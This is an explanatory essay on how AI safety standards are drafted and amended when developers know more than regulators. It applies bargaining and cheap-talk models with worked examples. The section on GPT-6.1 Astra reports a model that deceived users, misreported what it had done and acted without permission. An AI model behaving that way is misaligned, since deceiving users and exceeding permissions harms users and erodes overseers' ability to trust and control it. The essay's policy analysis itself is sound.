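# How AI safety standards are drafted and amended when developers know more than the other parties

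## Who bargains over AI safety standards, and what developers know that others do not

An AI safety standard states what a company must do about the risks of the AI models it trains. It might require the company to test a model for hacking ability before release, or to report accidents to a government office. Some standards are laws, while others are agency rules, voluntary codes, or technical documents written by committees of engineers. In every case, several parties want different wording, and they must agree on one text or have no standard.

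Developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models (EU law calls them "providers"), take part in nearly all of this bargaining. They tend to know more than anyone else about the models the standards would cover. A legislature that wants to limit lead in drinking water can have the water tested, but outsiders can test an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model only if the company gives them access.

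Political scientists have long studied a similar problem in legislatures, where a committee often understands a bill better than the full chamber that votes on it. Their models cover who can write a text, who can amend it, and how much the better-informed side reveals. Applying these models to AI safety standards first requires identifying the parties and what developers know that the others do not.

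### The parties and what they want

Agencies have to apply whatever the bargaining produces, so they want duties they can check. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, applies the rules. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the federal government, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. An agency's role depends heavily on its mandate. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, concentrates on national security risks, and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

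Legislators write statutes, and presidents and governors sign or veto them. All of them answer to people who fear AI and people who fear losing the industry, and the balance of influence between these groups can shift quickly. Hatheway notes that the White House issued an executive order targeting state AI rules in December 2025. By May 2026, according to press reports Hatheway discusses, it was considering a government review of new models before release.

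Developers want freedom to release their models, low compliance costs and predictable rules, but a large developer may still sincerely prefer a fairly strict standard. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep pace, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed the idea. A large developer may also favour a strict standard because it hinders competitors. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a theoretical paper on regulators who know less than the companies they regulate, warns that putting the burden of proof on developers may raise the cost of entering the market and so favour well-resourced incumbents.

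Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, says many downstream firms, which build products on another company's model, rely heavily on the developer to manage risks in the model's development and to supply information about the risks that remain. A safety standard matters to these firms mostly as a way to get that information.

Civil society groups tend to want checks that do not depend on a company's word. Hatheway calls for a network of independent research institutes with their own computers and stable funding. The best-known existing outside evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and receives computing credits from the labs it works with. Evaluators without such a relationship often cannot get full access. Depending on the labs they test is awkward for even honest evaluators, and it reflects a large imbalance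 in resources. By Hatheway's figures, private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

### Four instruments, and how binding each one is

A safety standard is binding to the extent that a legal penalty, or some other legal consequence, follows from ignoring it.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* summary lists failure to supply requested information properly among the grounds for a fine. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). But statutes usually contain little technical detail. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced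 models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" without specifying which tests they must run, so much of the substantive bargaining happens over subordinate documents.

A statute can authorize an agency to fill in such detail by writing rules. A rule is as binding as the statute if the agency stays within its authority and follows the required procedure; otherwise a court can strike it down. An agency without this authority can still publish guidance or sign voluntary agreements with companies, such as CAISI's testing agreements with developers.

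A code of practice sits in between. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), calls the EU's code a voluntary tool that developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. Developers face no penalty for not signing, but the Act still applies to them. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

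Finally, technical standards come from standards bodies, where committees of experts agree on methods and measurements. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it. EU law gives legal effect to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. Almost every company may therefore end up following a voluntary standard.

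### What Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview

Private knowledge is facts that one party has and the others cannot check. Test results on an unreleased model are the standard example, and two good cases occurred in 2026.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at hacking. In those tests the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic says its own safety rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model.

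Anthropic staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. For six weeks, they knew something about the state of AI hacking that a legislator drafting a bill on the subject could not look up. Anthropic set the terms on which outsiders got access. It gave the model to external testers, some of them in government, and its *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that received it for defensive security work. Over 40 others also got access.

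Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of its model Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June and could confirm only part of the claimed jump. It assessed the skill of exploiting known software flaws separately from the skill of finding them. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws was unclear. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record across 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws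 on the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms.

Some of the public dispute arose because outsiders were discussing a different version of Mythos Preview from the one Anthropic's partners had. Early comparisons put the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but several of them used an early checkpoint, and the partners' version was much stronger.

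A government evaluator with direct access did somewhat better. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the institute said it could not tell whether the model would beat well-defended systems, which is close to the main question for anyone deciding how strict a standard should be.

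Then, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that stop ordinary users from using it for hacking. The company itself again judged that these safeguards were now good enough.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-6.1 Astra

The public had less information about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI did not release it. OpenAI confirmed that decision on 28 September 2026, and Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, gave the reasons that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal. The model deceived users more than its predecessor did, at times misreporting what it had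 or had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

There is no particular reason to doubt this account, since OpenAI gave up a launch just before its annual developer conference. Still, OpenAI ran the tests, set the passing threshold and judged that the model had missed it. An agency writing a rule about deceptive models would need to know how far Astra fell short and whether rival companies' models already on sale would have passed, and an announcement that a model failed does not establish either.

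### Two kinds of private knowledge

Some of what OpenAI knew about Astra is relevant to how strict the safety standard should be for everyone. If models at Astra's level tend to deceive their users, that is a reason for tighter rules no matter who builds them, and any party that cares about the harm would revise its view if it learned this.

The rest concerns only OpenAI's own position: how many months a fix would take, how much revenue the delay would cost, and whether the company would refuse to sign a code that required the fix. An agency that learned all this would know better how much it could demand of the company, but it would have no new reason to think deception more or less dangerous.

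Economists make the same distinction when they study auctions. The amount of oil under a field matters to every bidder, and a bidder with a good geologist knows something about it that the others would also find useful. How badly a collector wants a certain painting matters mostly to that collector. These two kinds of private information call for different remedies. An agency needs tests and people who can interpret them to learn about danger, but to learn what a developer would really accept, it has to see through the developer's bargaining position.

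In practice, one test result often shows both how risky a model is and how much its developer would lose under a strict rule. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a copy of the Journal's story, quotes Jain on a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and "avoiding laziness", meaning a model that gives up when a task gets difficult. An agency that saw a measurement of that trade-off would learn how risky such models are and how much usefulness, and presumably money, OpenAI would sacrifice under a strict rule. Likewise, the Mythos results were evidence both for restricting powerful hacking models in general and of how much business Anthropic would forgo under a restriction. Developers have a decent excuse for keeping such results confidential, and an agency that hears only a summary has to wonder whether the developer is reporting a safety finding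 or negotiating.

### A scale for strictness

Strictness can be scored from 0, no duties, to 10, the strictest standard anyone has in mind. Each party has an ideal point, the strictness it would choose if it decided alone, and its satisfaction falls as the text moves away from that point in either direction. An agency whose ideal point is 8 prefers a standard of 7 to one of 5, and likes 6 and 10 equally. Some models square the distance, which gives large gaps disproportionate weight. The bias is the distance between the ideal point of the party with the knowledge and that of the party that decides.

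Suppose an agency believes that a new class of models is fairly harmless. Its ideal point is 4 and the developer's is 2, a bias of 2. The developer then runs a test and discovers that the models are dangerous. If the agency knew this, its ideal point would be 8.

The developer's ideal point depends on what else the test revealed. If the result is purely about danger, the developer's ideal point rises by the same amount, to 6, and the bias stays at 2. The standard would stay at 4 if the developer hid the result and rise to 8 if it disclosed it. Both are 2 away from the developer's ideal point, so it gains nothing by hiding the result.

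But suppose the test also shows that safeguards for this model will be expensive. The developer's ideal point then rises only to 4, and the bias doubles. If the developer keeps quiet and the agency assumes there is nothing to report, the developer gets the standard it wants. If it discloses the result, it gets a standard 4 stricter than it wants. The danger is the same as before, but the higher cost of compliance gives the developer a strong reason to say nothing.

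The scale is crude because a real safety standard covers testing, security, reporting and much else, and a party can be strict on one and relaxed on another. Models of this kind also assume that companies calculate their interests consistently. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* makes the same assumption but acknowledges that real developers may be risk-averse, reason imperfectly or coordinate with one another.

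### Four questions about procedure

The text of a standard depends heavily on procedure as well as on the parties' ideal points. With an agency at 8 and a developer at 4, the outcome could lie almost anywhere between them. The answers to four questions describe the procedure in each case.

The proposal right is the power to write the text that the other parties react to or vote on. Hatheway objects to the White House plan of May 2026 partly because a working group that included industry executives would have developed the options for reviewing the industry's models.

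The amendment right is the power to change a standard's text before adoption. Without it, a party that dislikes one clause must accept or reject the whole text.

Adopting a standard might require a majority of legislators, a governor's signature, a consensus of committee members or the consent of the companies themselves. A party whose approval is necessary can hold out for concessions even if it drafts none of the text.

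The fallback is the state of affairs that applies if nobody agrees on a text. People tend to forget it, perhaps because the parties are trying to avoid it. If a developer turns down a testing agreement with CAISI and no other duty applies, the fallback on that point is 0. A developer that turns down the EU's code still faces the AI Act and its fines, so its fallback might be 5 or 6. The first developer can credibly threaten to walk away. The second developer's threat is less credible because it would still have to comply with the Act, with more paperwork.

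## What bargaining models predict when everyone knows the same facts

Suppose for now that everyone knows how dangerous the newest AI models are, what safeguards cost, and how strict a standard each party wants. Developers then have no informational advantage, and any power over the standard's text comes from procedure. Economists and political scientists analyzed this case decades ago, mostly for public budgets. Some of their results apply well to safety standards, but others have to be applied with great care.

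### The median voter result

Suppose five legislators have ideal points of 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 on the strictness scale. Anyone may propose a standard, and they vote on the proposals two at a time. The winning standard is 3, the ideal point of the middle legislator. Only the legislators at 7 and 9 would vote to raise it to 5, and only those at 1 and 2 would vote to lower it to 2. This is the median voter result, which holds when the options lie along one line and each voter's satisfaction falls steadily on both sides of an ideal point. A legislator gains nothing by being extreme. If the one at 9 moved to 10, the standard would still be 3.

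The result depends on free competition between proposals. If somebody offers the middle legislator a 6, that legislator can refuse and wait for somebody else to offer a 3. In practice, one committee, agency or company often writes the only proposal.

### When only one party can propose

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models what happens when only one party can make proposals. For example, a school superintendent writes a budget and local residents vote on it under a closed rule, which means they can accept or reject the budget but nobody can amend it before the vote.

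Suppose a drafting committee wants a standard of 10, and the same five legislators can only vote yes or no. If they reject the committee's text, no standard applies, so the fallback is 0. The middle legislator, at 3, must choose between the text and 0. Zero is 3 points too lax, so any text up to 6 is at least as good. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes.) The legislators at 7 and 9 also prefer 6 to 0, which makes a majority. The committee proposes 6 because it knows that the middle legislator would vote against 6.1 and the text would fail.

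The outcome is twice as strict as the one open competition would produce, and the middle legislator is no better off than with no standard.

Now suppose an existing law sets the fallback at 2. This is only 1 point below the middle legislator's ideal point of 3, so the legislator accepts nothing above 4. In general, if the middle legislator's ideal point is m and the fallback q is below it, the highest proposal the legislator accepts is 2m − q.

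| Fallback | What the middle legislator (ideal point 3) accepts | What a committee that wants 10 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 3 | only 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 (no change) |

Raising the fallback from 0 to 3 counterintuitively makes the final text laxer. The committee's power consists of the threat to leave the people who must approve with the fallback, and that threat weakens as the fallback becomes less bad for them. Once the fallback reaches or passes the middle legislator's ideal point, the committee cannot get any increase through.

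The same reasoning can favour lax standards. Suppose a law with a strictness of 10 takes effect on a fixed date unless the legislature replaces it. The middle legislator prefers a 6, and an industry-friendly committee controls the replacement. That legislator would accept anything from 2 to 10, so the committee can get a standard as lax as 2.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed using Oregon's school law to test the theory. Without asking its voters, a district could raise a sum based on its 1916 finances, plus 6 percent a year. Districts with a small base in 1916 had a very low fallback, often zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would have higher school budgets than otherwise similar ones, because their voters had to choose between the official figure and almost no money for schools. They were still developing the statistical test when the paper appeared.

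When Congress was considering bills to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years, Romer and Rosenthal warned that the reviews could strengthen the agencies they were meant to discipline, because legislators would not let an important programme's budget fall to zero. A safety standard with an expiry date has the same weakness. Suppose the middle legislator prefers a standard of 3. If a standard of 3 stays in force until someone replaces it, no committee can persuade that legislator to accept a different one. If it lapses to 0 unless it is renewed, a committee that wants 10 can get 6, and a committee that wants 1 can get 1.

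Sometimes the approving party is a developer deciding whether to sign a voluntary code. Suppose its ideal point is 1. If the fallback is 0, it will sign nothing above 2. If a statute would otherwise hold it to 5, it will sign anything up to 5, and perhaps a little above that to avoid the statute's extra paperwork. Romer and Rosenthal's proof also covers this case, since a fallback can get worse for the approving party even if the level it sets stays the same. An agency drafting a voluntary code should therefore care about the law that applies to developers who don't sign at least as much as about the code's wording.

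The middle legislator does not always cast the deciding vote. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge, with three voters who differ in how much they dislike overspending. The better the old bridge is, the less spending the department can get passed, and the deciding vote moves back and forth among the three as the bridge's condition changes. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win a majority for a new one so expensive that all three voters would prefer to spend less.

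This prediction depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that there is only one vote, so legislators cannot reject a 6 in the hope of being offered a 4 next month. The second is that the proposer knows exactly what legislators will accept. A proposer who has to guess may ask for too much and be left with the fallback, which gives the approving party a reason to understate what it would accept.

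### Dividing a benefit by majority vote

Strictness is one number that applies to everybody, but parties also bargain over who gets what. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) provides the standard model of this. An odd number of members, n, must divide a benefit worth 1. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. If a majority accepts it, the game ends. If not, the benefit shrinks to a fraction δ of its value and the next round begins.

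To solve the closed-rule version, start with what a member gains by voting no. Before a new round all members have the same prospects, so each expects 1/n. After one round's delay that is worth δ/n, and this is therefore the price of a vote. The proposer has to buy (n−1)/2 votes and keeps the rest:

proposer's share = 1 − δ(n−1)/(2n)

With three members and a benefit that delay doesn't reduce (n = 3, δ = 1), the proposer gives one member a third of the benefit in return for a vote, keeps two thirds, and leaves the other member nothing. With 51 members and the same δ, the proposer keeps 51 percent, 25 others get about 2 percent each, and 25 get nothing. If each round of delay instead halves the benefit, members accept smaller shares, and the proposer in the 51-member group keeps about 75 percent. The first proposal passes in every case.

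An open rule lets members amend the text before the final decision. In this game, a randomly chosen second member responds to each proposal by either endorsing it, which sends it to a vote, or replacing it with another, which uses up a round. The first proposer now needs someone who would rather endorse the text than take over the drafting, even though drafting is worth more to a member than voting.

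With three members, allowing amendments cuts the share a proposer keeps when a text passes from 2/3 to 4/7, and raises the partner's share from 1/3 to 3/7. Let V be the value of being the proposer, and assume delay does not reduce the value of an agreement. The proposer offers V to one of the other two members and keeps 1 − V. One of those two is then chosen at random to respond. Half the time it is the member who was offered V, who endorses the proposal. Otherwise it is the member who was offered nothing, who amends it, and the first proposer's expected share falls to that of an ordinary member, (1 − V)/2. So V = ½(1 − V) + ¼(1 − V), which gives V = 3/7.

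In larger groups the open rule causes long delays. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, found a gap in the original analysis, which assumed that a member who would amend a text would also vote against it. Many members would amend the text if they had the chance but would vote for it rather than start again, and winning their votes takes a smaller offer than winning their endorsement. A proposer therefore offers a few members enough to endorse the text, makes the smaller offer to enough others to complete a majority, and gambles that the member picked at random to endorse or amend it will be one of the few.

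With 51 patient members, the proposer offers 7 of them about 5.4 percent each and another 18 about 2 percent each, leaves 25 with nothing, and keeps 27 percent. Only 7 of the 50 possible reviewers would endorse the proposal, so each proposal has a 14 percent chance of reaching a vote. The expected delay is about six rounds, whereas Baron and Ferejohn's analysis implied one round. The number of endorsers grows only with the square root of the membership, so larger bodies face longer delays.

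The open rule is still fairer than the closed rule, since the proposer keeps 27 percent instead of 51, but the gain in fairness is smaller than Baron and Ferejohn thought. Whether that gain justifies the delay depends on how much value each round of delay destroys. If each round destroys half the value, the 51 members wait four rounds on average and lose two thirds of the expected benefit. Every member, including those who do not make the first proposal, would then receive more on average under the closed rule.

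Britz and Gersbach suggest having a small, representative committee work under an open rule, then having the full body vote yes or no on its text. They studied only equilibria in which members behave the same way whenever they face the same situation, and they do not rule out others. Their model also assumes that members are identical and equally likely to propose, which is rarely true of a company and a charity.

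People seem to vote roughly as selfishly as these models assume. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2000) ran an experiment in which subjects played the game under both rules. Subjects' votes depended on their own shares, and how the rest was divided among the others had no significant effect. Results under the two rules differed much more in later play than in early play, so subjects apparently needed time to learn the value of the right to amend.

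### What a safety standard divides

A safety standard distributes burdens instead of money. Someone has to run the tests and pay for them. Exemptions relieve some firms of a duty, and a grace period is valuable to a company whose safeguards are a year behind its rivals'. Definitions largely determine who bears these burdens. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act separates the makers of general-purpose models from other firms partly by the amount of computation involved, while California's failed bill SB 1047 used the amount of money invested. A threshold just above the size of a company's largest model could save that company a lot of money.

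Baron and Ferejohn's model, applied directly, implies that a drafter will give exemptions and grace periods to just enough parties to pass the text and leave the others with the full burden. That is a decent first guess for a legislature, but a poor one for the many drafting processes that have no vote. An agency can hear everyone's comments and then decide alone. A company that signs a voluntary code commits only itself, so a drafter who wants five signatures has to satisfy all five companies.

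Requiring unanimity shrinks the proposer's advantage. With three patient members and a closed rule, the proposer would have to give each of the others a third and would keep only a third.

The random choice of proposer is unrealistic too. Members accept a share of δ/n because any of them may write the next text. If the same party writes every draft, the others can expect little from the next round, so they will accept almost nothing in this one. A committee that looks balanced but has a permanent drafter may be closer to Romer and Rosenthal's model than to Baron and Ferejohn's.

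Safety also benefits people who get no exemption, so the parties are bargaining over a shared good and private favours at once. Volden and Wiseman (2007), in *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods*, modelled a legislature that divides one budget between the two. They found that a proposer can exploit partners who strongly want the collective good, providing less of it and keeping more private benefits, because it takes little to win those partners' support. A civil society group that badly wants some testing requirement may likewise accept many exemptions for the drafter's friends rather than have no standard.

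### How a weak standard can lower safety

Laufer and colleagues show that when several firms build a product in sequence, a text with a higher number does not always mean more safety, although it has in the cases so far. Their model has a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist that adapts it for some use, such as medical screening.

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one firm or both. The two firms then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the developer builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist decides whether to raise that level before the product goes on sale. Safer products earn more, but each extra step of safety costs more than the last. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

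In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that matters, revenue equals the final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split revenue evenly and there is no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Each firm earns 0.1875. The developer invests because the specialist will add 0.25 regardless of the safety level it receives, so any safety the developer leaves out lowers the final level and the developer's revenue.

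Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, slightly below what the firms were already doing. This makes the final product less safe than it was with no rule, because the developer can now invest nothing and the specialist will have to supply the whole 0.49 to stay legal. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business.

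With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety from 0.5 to the floor itself. A floor of 0.49 therefore reduces safety by only 0.01, while one near 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer prefers to go on as before and the rule has no effect. A floor above 0.5 raises safety, as long as the specialist can afford to comply.

Laufer and colleagues work through the 0.49 case with a negotiated revenue split that maximises the firms' joint profit. Final safety again falls to 0.49. This time the developer keeps investing almost as much as before but takes about 88 percent of the revenue, and the specialist only breaks even. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this shape, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire under any fixed split that gives both firms a share.

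Floors on both firms can do much better. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could not have reached this outcome through a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would go back to adding 0.25 once the developer had paid for its part. The law makes the promise enforceable, which gives companies an honest commercial reason to ask for regulation, in addition to the less flattering reason that it burdens their competitors.

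The bargaining model assumes that buyers pay for safety, but many AI risks fall on people who never bought the product. It also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer skipped. Some risks inside an AI model may be very expensive for a downstream firm to fix later, in which case the developer has to keep investing or the specialist will give up and the revenue will disappear. The danger is greatest where late fixes are feasible but costly.

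Still, the result shows a problem with a common type of compromise. Developers help draft nearly every AI safety standard, while the thousands of firms that build on their models mostly do not. When a draft is too strict to pass, the easy concession is to soften the developers' duties and leave a modest duty on the downstream firms. In the even-split example, a developer would gladly propose such a text, since it raises the developer's profit by almost a third. An agency that compares the text with having no rule would probably accept it, because a minimal requirement seems better than none, but the agency would end up with less safety than if the talks had failed.

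A token safety floor for the developer would not stop it from cutting back. In the same example, the floor would have to be about 0.24, close to the 0.25 the developer chose with no rule. An agency negotiating a weaker standard therefore needs to know how much the developer would spend on safety without a rule, which the developer is best placed to know.

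## How private knowledge changes the choice between open and closed rules

An agency that lacks a fact can ask the developer for it. But the developer knows what the agency will do with the answer, and if nobody can check that answer, the developer can slant it without penalty. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much accurate information they can convey. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap-talk models from models in which a party can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Political scientists later used Crawford and Sobel's result to explain why legislatures often vote to give up their own right to amend a bill.

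### What a developer can credibly say

Suppose a developer has tested a new class of models and knows how dangerous they are. Danger and strictness both run from 0 to 10, and as far as the agency knows, every level of danger is equally likely. The agency wants strictness to equal danger. The developer also wants stricter rules for more dangerous models, but always wants 1 point less than the agency does, so the bias is 1. Each side's dissatisfaction is its squared error, the square of the distance between the final text and the text it wanted.

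If the agency believed whatever the developer reported, a developer that found a danger of 6 would report 5 and get the standard it wants. An agency that expected this would add 1 to every report. The developer would then report 4, the agency would learn to add 2, and so on. The agency therefore can't believe any exact figure, even though the two sides want nearly the same thing.

A vaguer statement is believable. Let the developer say only whether the danger is below or above some cutoff c. An agency that hears "below" sets the middle of the lower range, c/2. One that hears "above" sets the middle of the upper range, (c + 10)/2. For both statements to be honest, a developer that finds a danger of exactly c must not care which of the two standards it gets. It wants c − 1, so c − 1 has to lie halfway between them:

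c − 1 = ½ [c/2 + (c + 10)/2]

This gives c = 7, and the agency sets either 3.5 or 8.5. A developer that finds a danger of 6 wants a 5, which is closer to 3.5 than to 8.5, so it truthfully says "below 7". One that finds a danger of 8 wants a 7 and truthfully says "above 7".

When the danger could be anywhere in a range of length L, the agency's average squared error is L²/12. With no information, the range has length 10 and the error is about 8.3. If the developer says "below 7", the error falls to 49/12, or about 4.1, and if it says "above 7", the error falls to 9/12, or 0.75. The developer says "below 7" 70 percent of the time, so even this crude report cuts the overall average to about 3.1, less than half the error with no information.

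"Above 7" is more informative than "below 7" because it narrows the danger to a range of 3 points instead of 7. It is also an admission, since a developer would like the agency to think the danger is below 7. An agency should therefore learn more from a developer's warnings about its own models than from its reassurances. The reverse holds for a developer that wants strict rules because they burden its competitors, so its reassurances are precise and its warnings are vague. An agency that can't tell which kind of rules a developer wants has trouble interpreting either message.

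With a smaller bias the developer can say more. Each range has to be shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, and with a bias of 1 there is no room for a third range. With a bias of 0.5 there is room, and the developer can credibly place the danger below 5.3, between 5.3 and 8.7, or above 8.7. The agency's error falls to 1.6. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria always take this form under fairly general assumptions, with the informed party revealing only which range the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the proof and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

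If the bias is large enough, the developer's claims tell the agency nothing. For a bias of b, the same equation gives a cutoff of 5 + 2b, which reaches 10 when b is 2.5. No danger level then lies above the cutoff. The developer would claim a low danger whatever it had found, so the agency does best to ignore the claim and set the standard at 5.

These figures are the best results that talk can achieve. Another equilibrium always exists in which the agency ignores whatever the developer says. Crawford and Sobel showed that before the developer learns how dangerous the model is, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most ranges. The developer also does worse when the agency doesn't believe it, because it too wants strict rules for very dangerous models.

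### Letting the developer write the standard

If the agency lets the developer write the standard and promises not to change it, the developer always sets the strictness at the danger minus 1. The agency's squared error is therefore always 1, against 3.1 with talk. (This puts the strictness below 0 when the danger is below 1. If the strictness can't go below 0, the average squared error is 0.93.) The agency accepts a standard that is always a little too lax in order to avoid one that is badly wrong.

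If the developer's bias is b, the agency's loss from letting the developer write the text is b². This exceeds 8.3, the loss from writing the text without the developer's knowledge, when b is above about 2.9. When b is between 2.5 and 2.9, the agency should disregard everything the developer tells it, but it would still do better to let the developer write the text than to write it itself.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) generalises the comparison. A decision-maker should hand over control rather than rely on what the informed party says, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. That uncertainty matters for AI standards because an agency can reduce it by investing in testing. With a bias of 1, the agency loses 1 by handing over the text. If its own evaluators could place the danger within a range of 3 points,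 it would lose only 9/12 by writing the standard itself. The two losses are equal at a range of about 3.5 points, so an agency that can narrow the range further does better by keeping control of the text.

The agency can also let the developer write the standard but set a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 1. A developer that finds a danger below 2 then writes 1, which is right on average, and the agency's error falls from 1 to 0.87. The gain grows with the bias. At a bias of 2.9, where giving the developer unlimited freedom is no better than deciding in ignorance, a minimum of 2.9 reduces the error to about 5.2. A statute that sets a minimum and lets companies write their own safety rules above it has roughly this structure, and the calculation suggests that it is sensible over a wide range of disagreement.

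### Gilligan and Krehbiel's case for the closed rule

Legislatures seldom give a committee the whole decision, since even under a closed rule the full chamber can reject the text. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) starts from the history of the US House of Representatives, which increasingly restricted amendments in the late nineteenth century. From 1868, a single motion could both bring a measure before the House and pass it. In each of the three years after 1876, the House passed major bills on terms that allowed neither amendment nor debate. A majority had to agree to these terms, and it is not obvious why it would.

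When everyone knows the facts, a closed rule only moves the text toward what the proposer wants, as with the school budgets Romer and Rosenthal studied. Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that when a committee is better informed than the chamber, the chamber gets something in return for a closed rule. In their model, the chamber first chooses an open or a closed rule. The committee then decides whether to pay for research into the policy's consequences. The chamber can see whether the committee did the research but not what it found. The committee then proposes a bill, and the chamber infers what it can from the bill before deciding.

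Under the open rule, the chamber can replace the committee's bill with anything, so the bill is only a statement and the outcome is the same as with cheap talk. If an agency replaces the chamber and a developer replaces the committee, the agency's error at a bias of 1 is again 3.1.

Under the closed rule, the developer's text limits which standard the agency can adopt. To illustrate Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, suppose the fallback is 5, the standard the agency would set if it knew nothing.

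| Danger | What the developer proposes | Result | Agency's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The danger minus 1 | Agency accepts | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | Agency accepts | 4.3 |
| 4 to 6 | A text the agency will reject | Fallback of 5 stays | 0.3 |
| 6 to 10 | The danger minus 1 | Agency accepts | 1 |

If the developer proposes 7, the agency can infer that the danger is 8. The agency would prefer 8, but it cannot amend the text, and it prefers 7 to 5. The developer has no reason to hide the truth because it knows that the agency will not use the inference against it.

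When the danger is closer to the fallback of 5, both sides end up with a laxer standard than either wants. A developer that finds a danger of 3.9 wants a standard of 2.9. But a developer that found a danger of 4.8 would also propose 2.9 if it could, to escape the fallback. The agency therefore treats any text between 1 and 5 as a sign that the danger is close to 5, and rejects it. The developer at 3.9 has to propose 1, even though both sides would prefer 2.9.

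The four rows average out at 1.53. This is half the error under the open rule, and half as much again as when the developer writes freely. The comparison depends heavily on the bias:

| Bias | Open rule | Closed rule, fallback 5 | Developer writes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3.08 | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 4.33 | 4.05 | 2.25 |

The closed rule gives the agency this precision but makes its standards laxer on average. Under the open rule, the standards are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax, but right on average. Under the closed rule, they are too lax by 1 on average, which is the average level the developer wants.

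The closed rule also gives the developer more reason to do research. If the developer has not studied the danger, the agency sets 5 under either rule, and the developer's average squared error is 9.3. Research lowers this to 4.1 under the open rule and 0.5 under the closed rule, so it is worth up to 5.25 to the developer under the open rule and up to 8.8 under the closed rule. If the research costs 7, the developer does it only under the closed rule. The agency's error then falls from 8.3 to 1.5, whereas under the open rule it would stay at 8.3 because the developer would have no knowledge to share.

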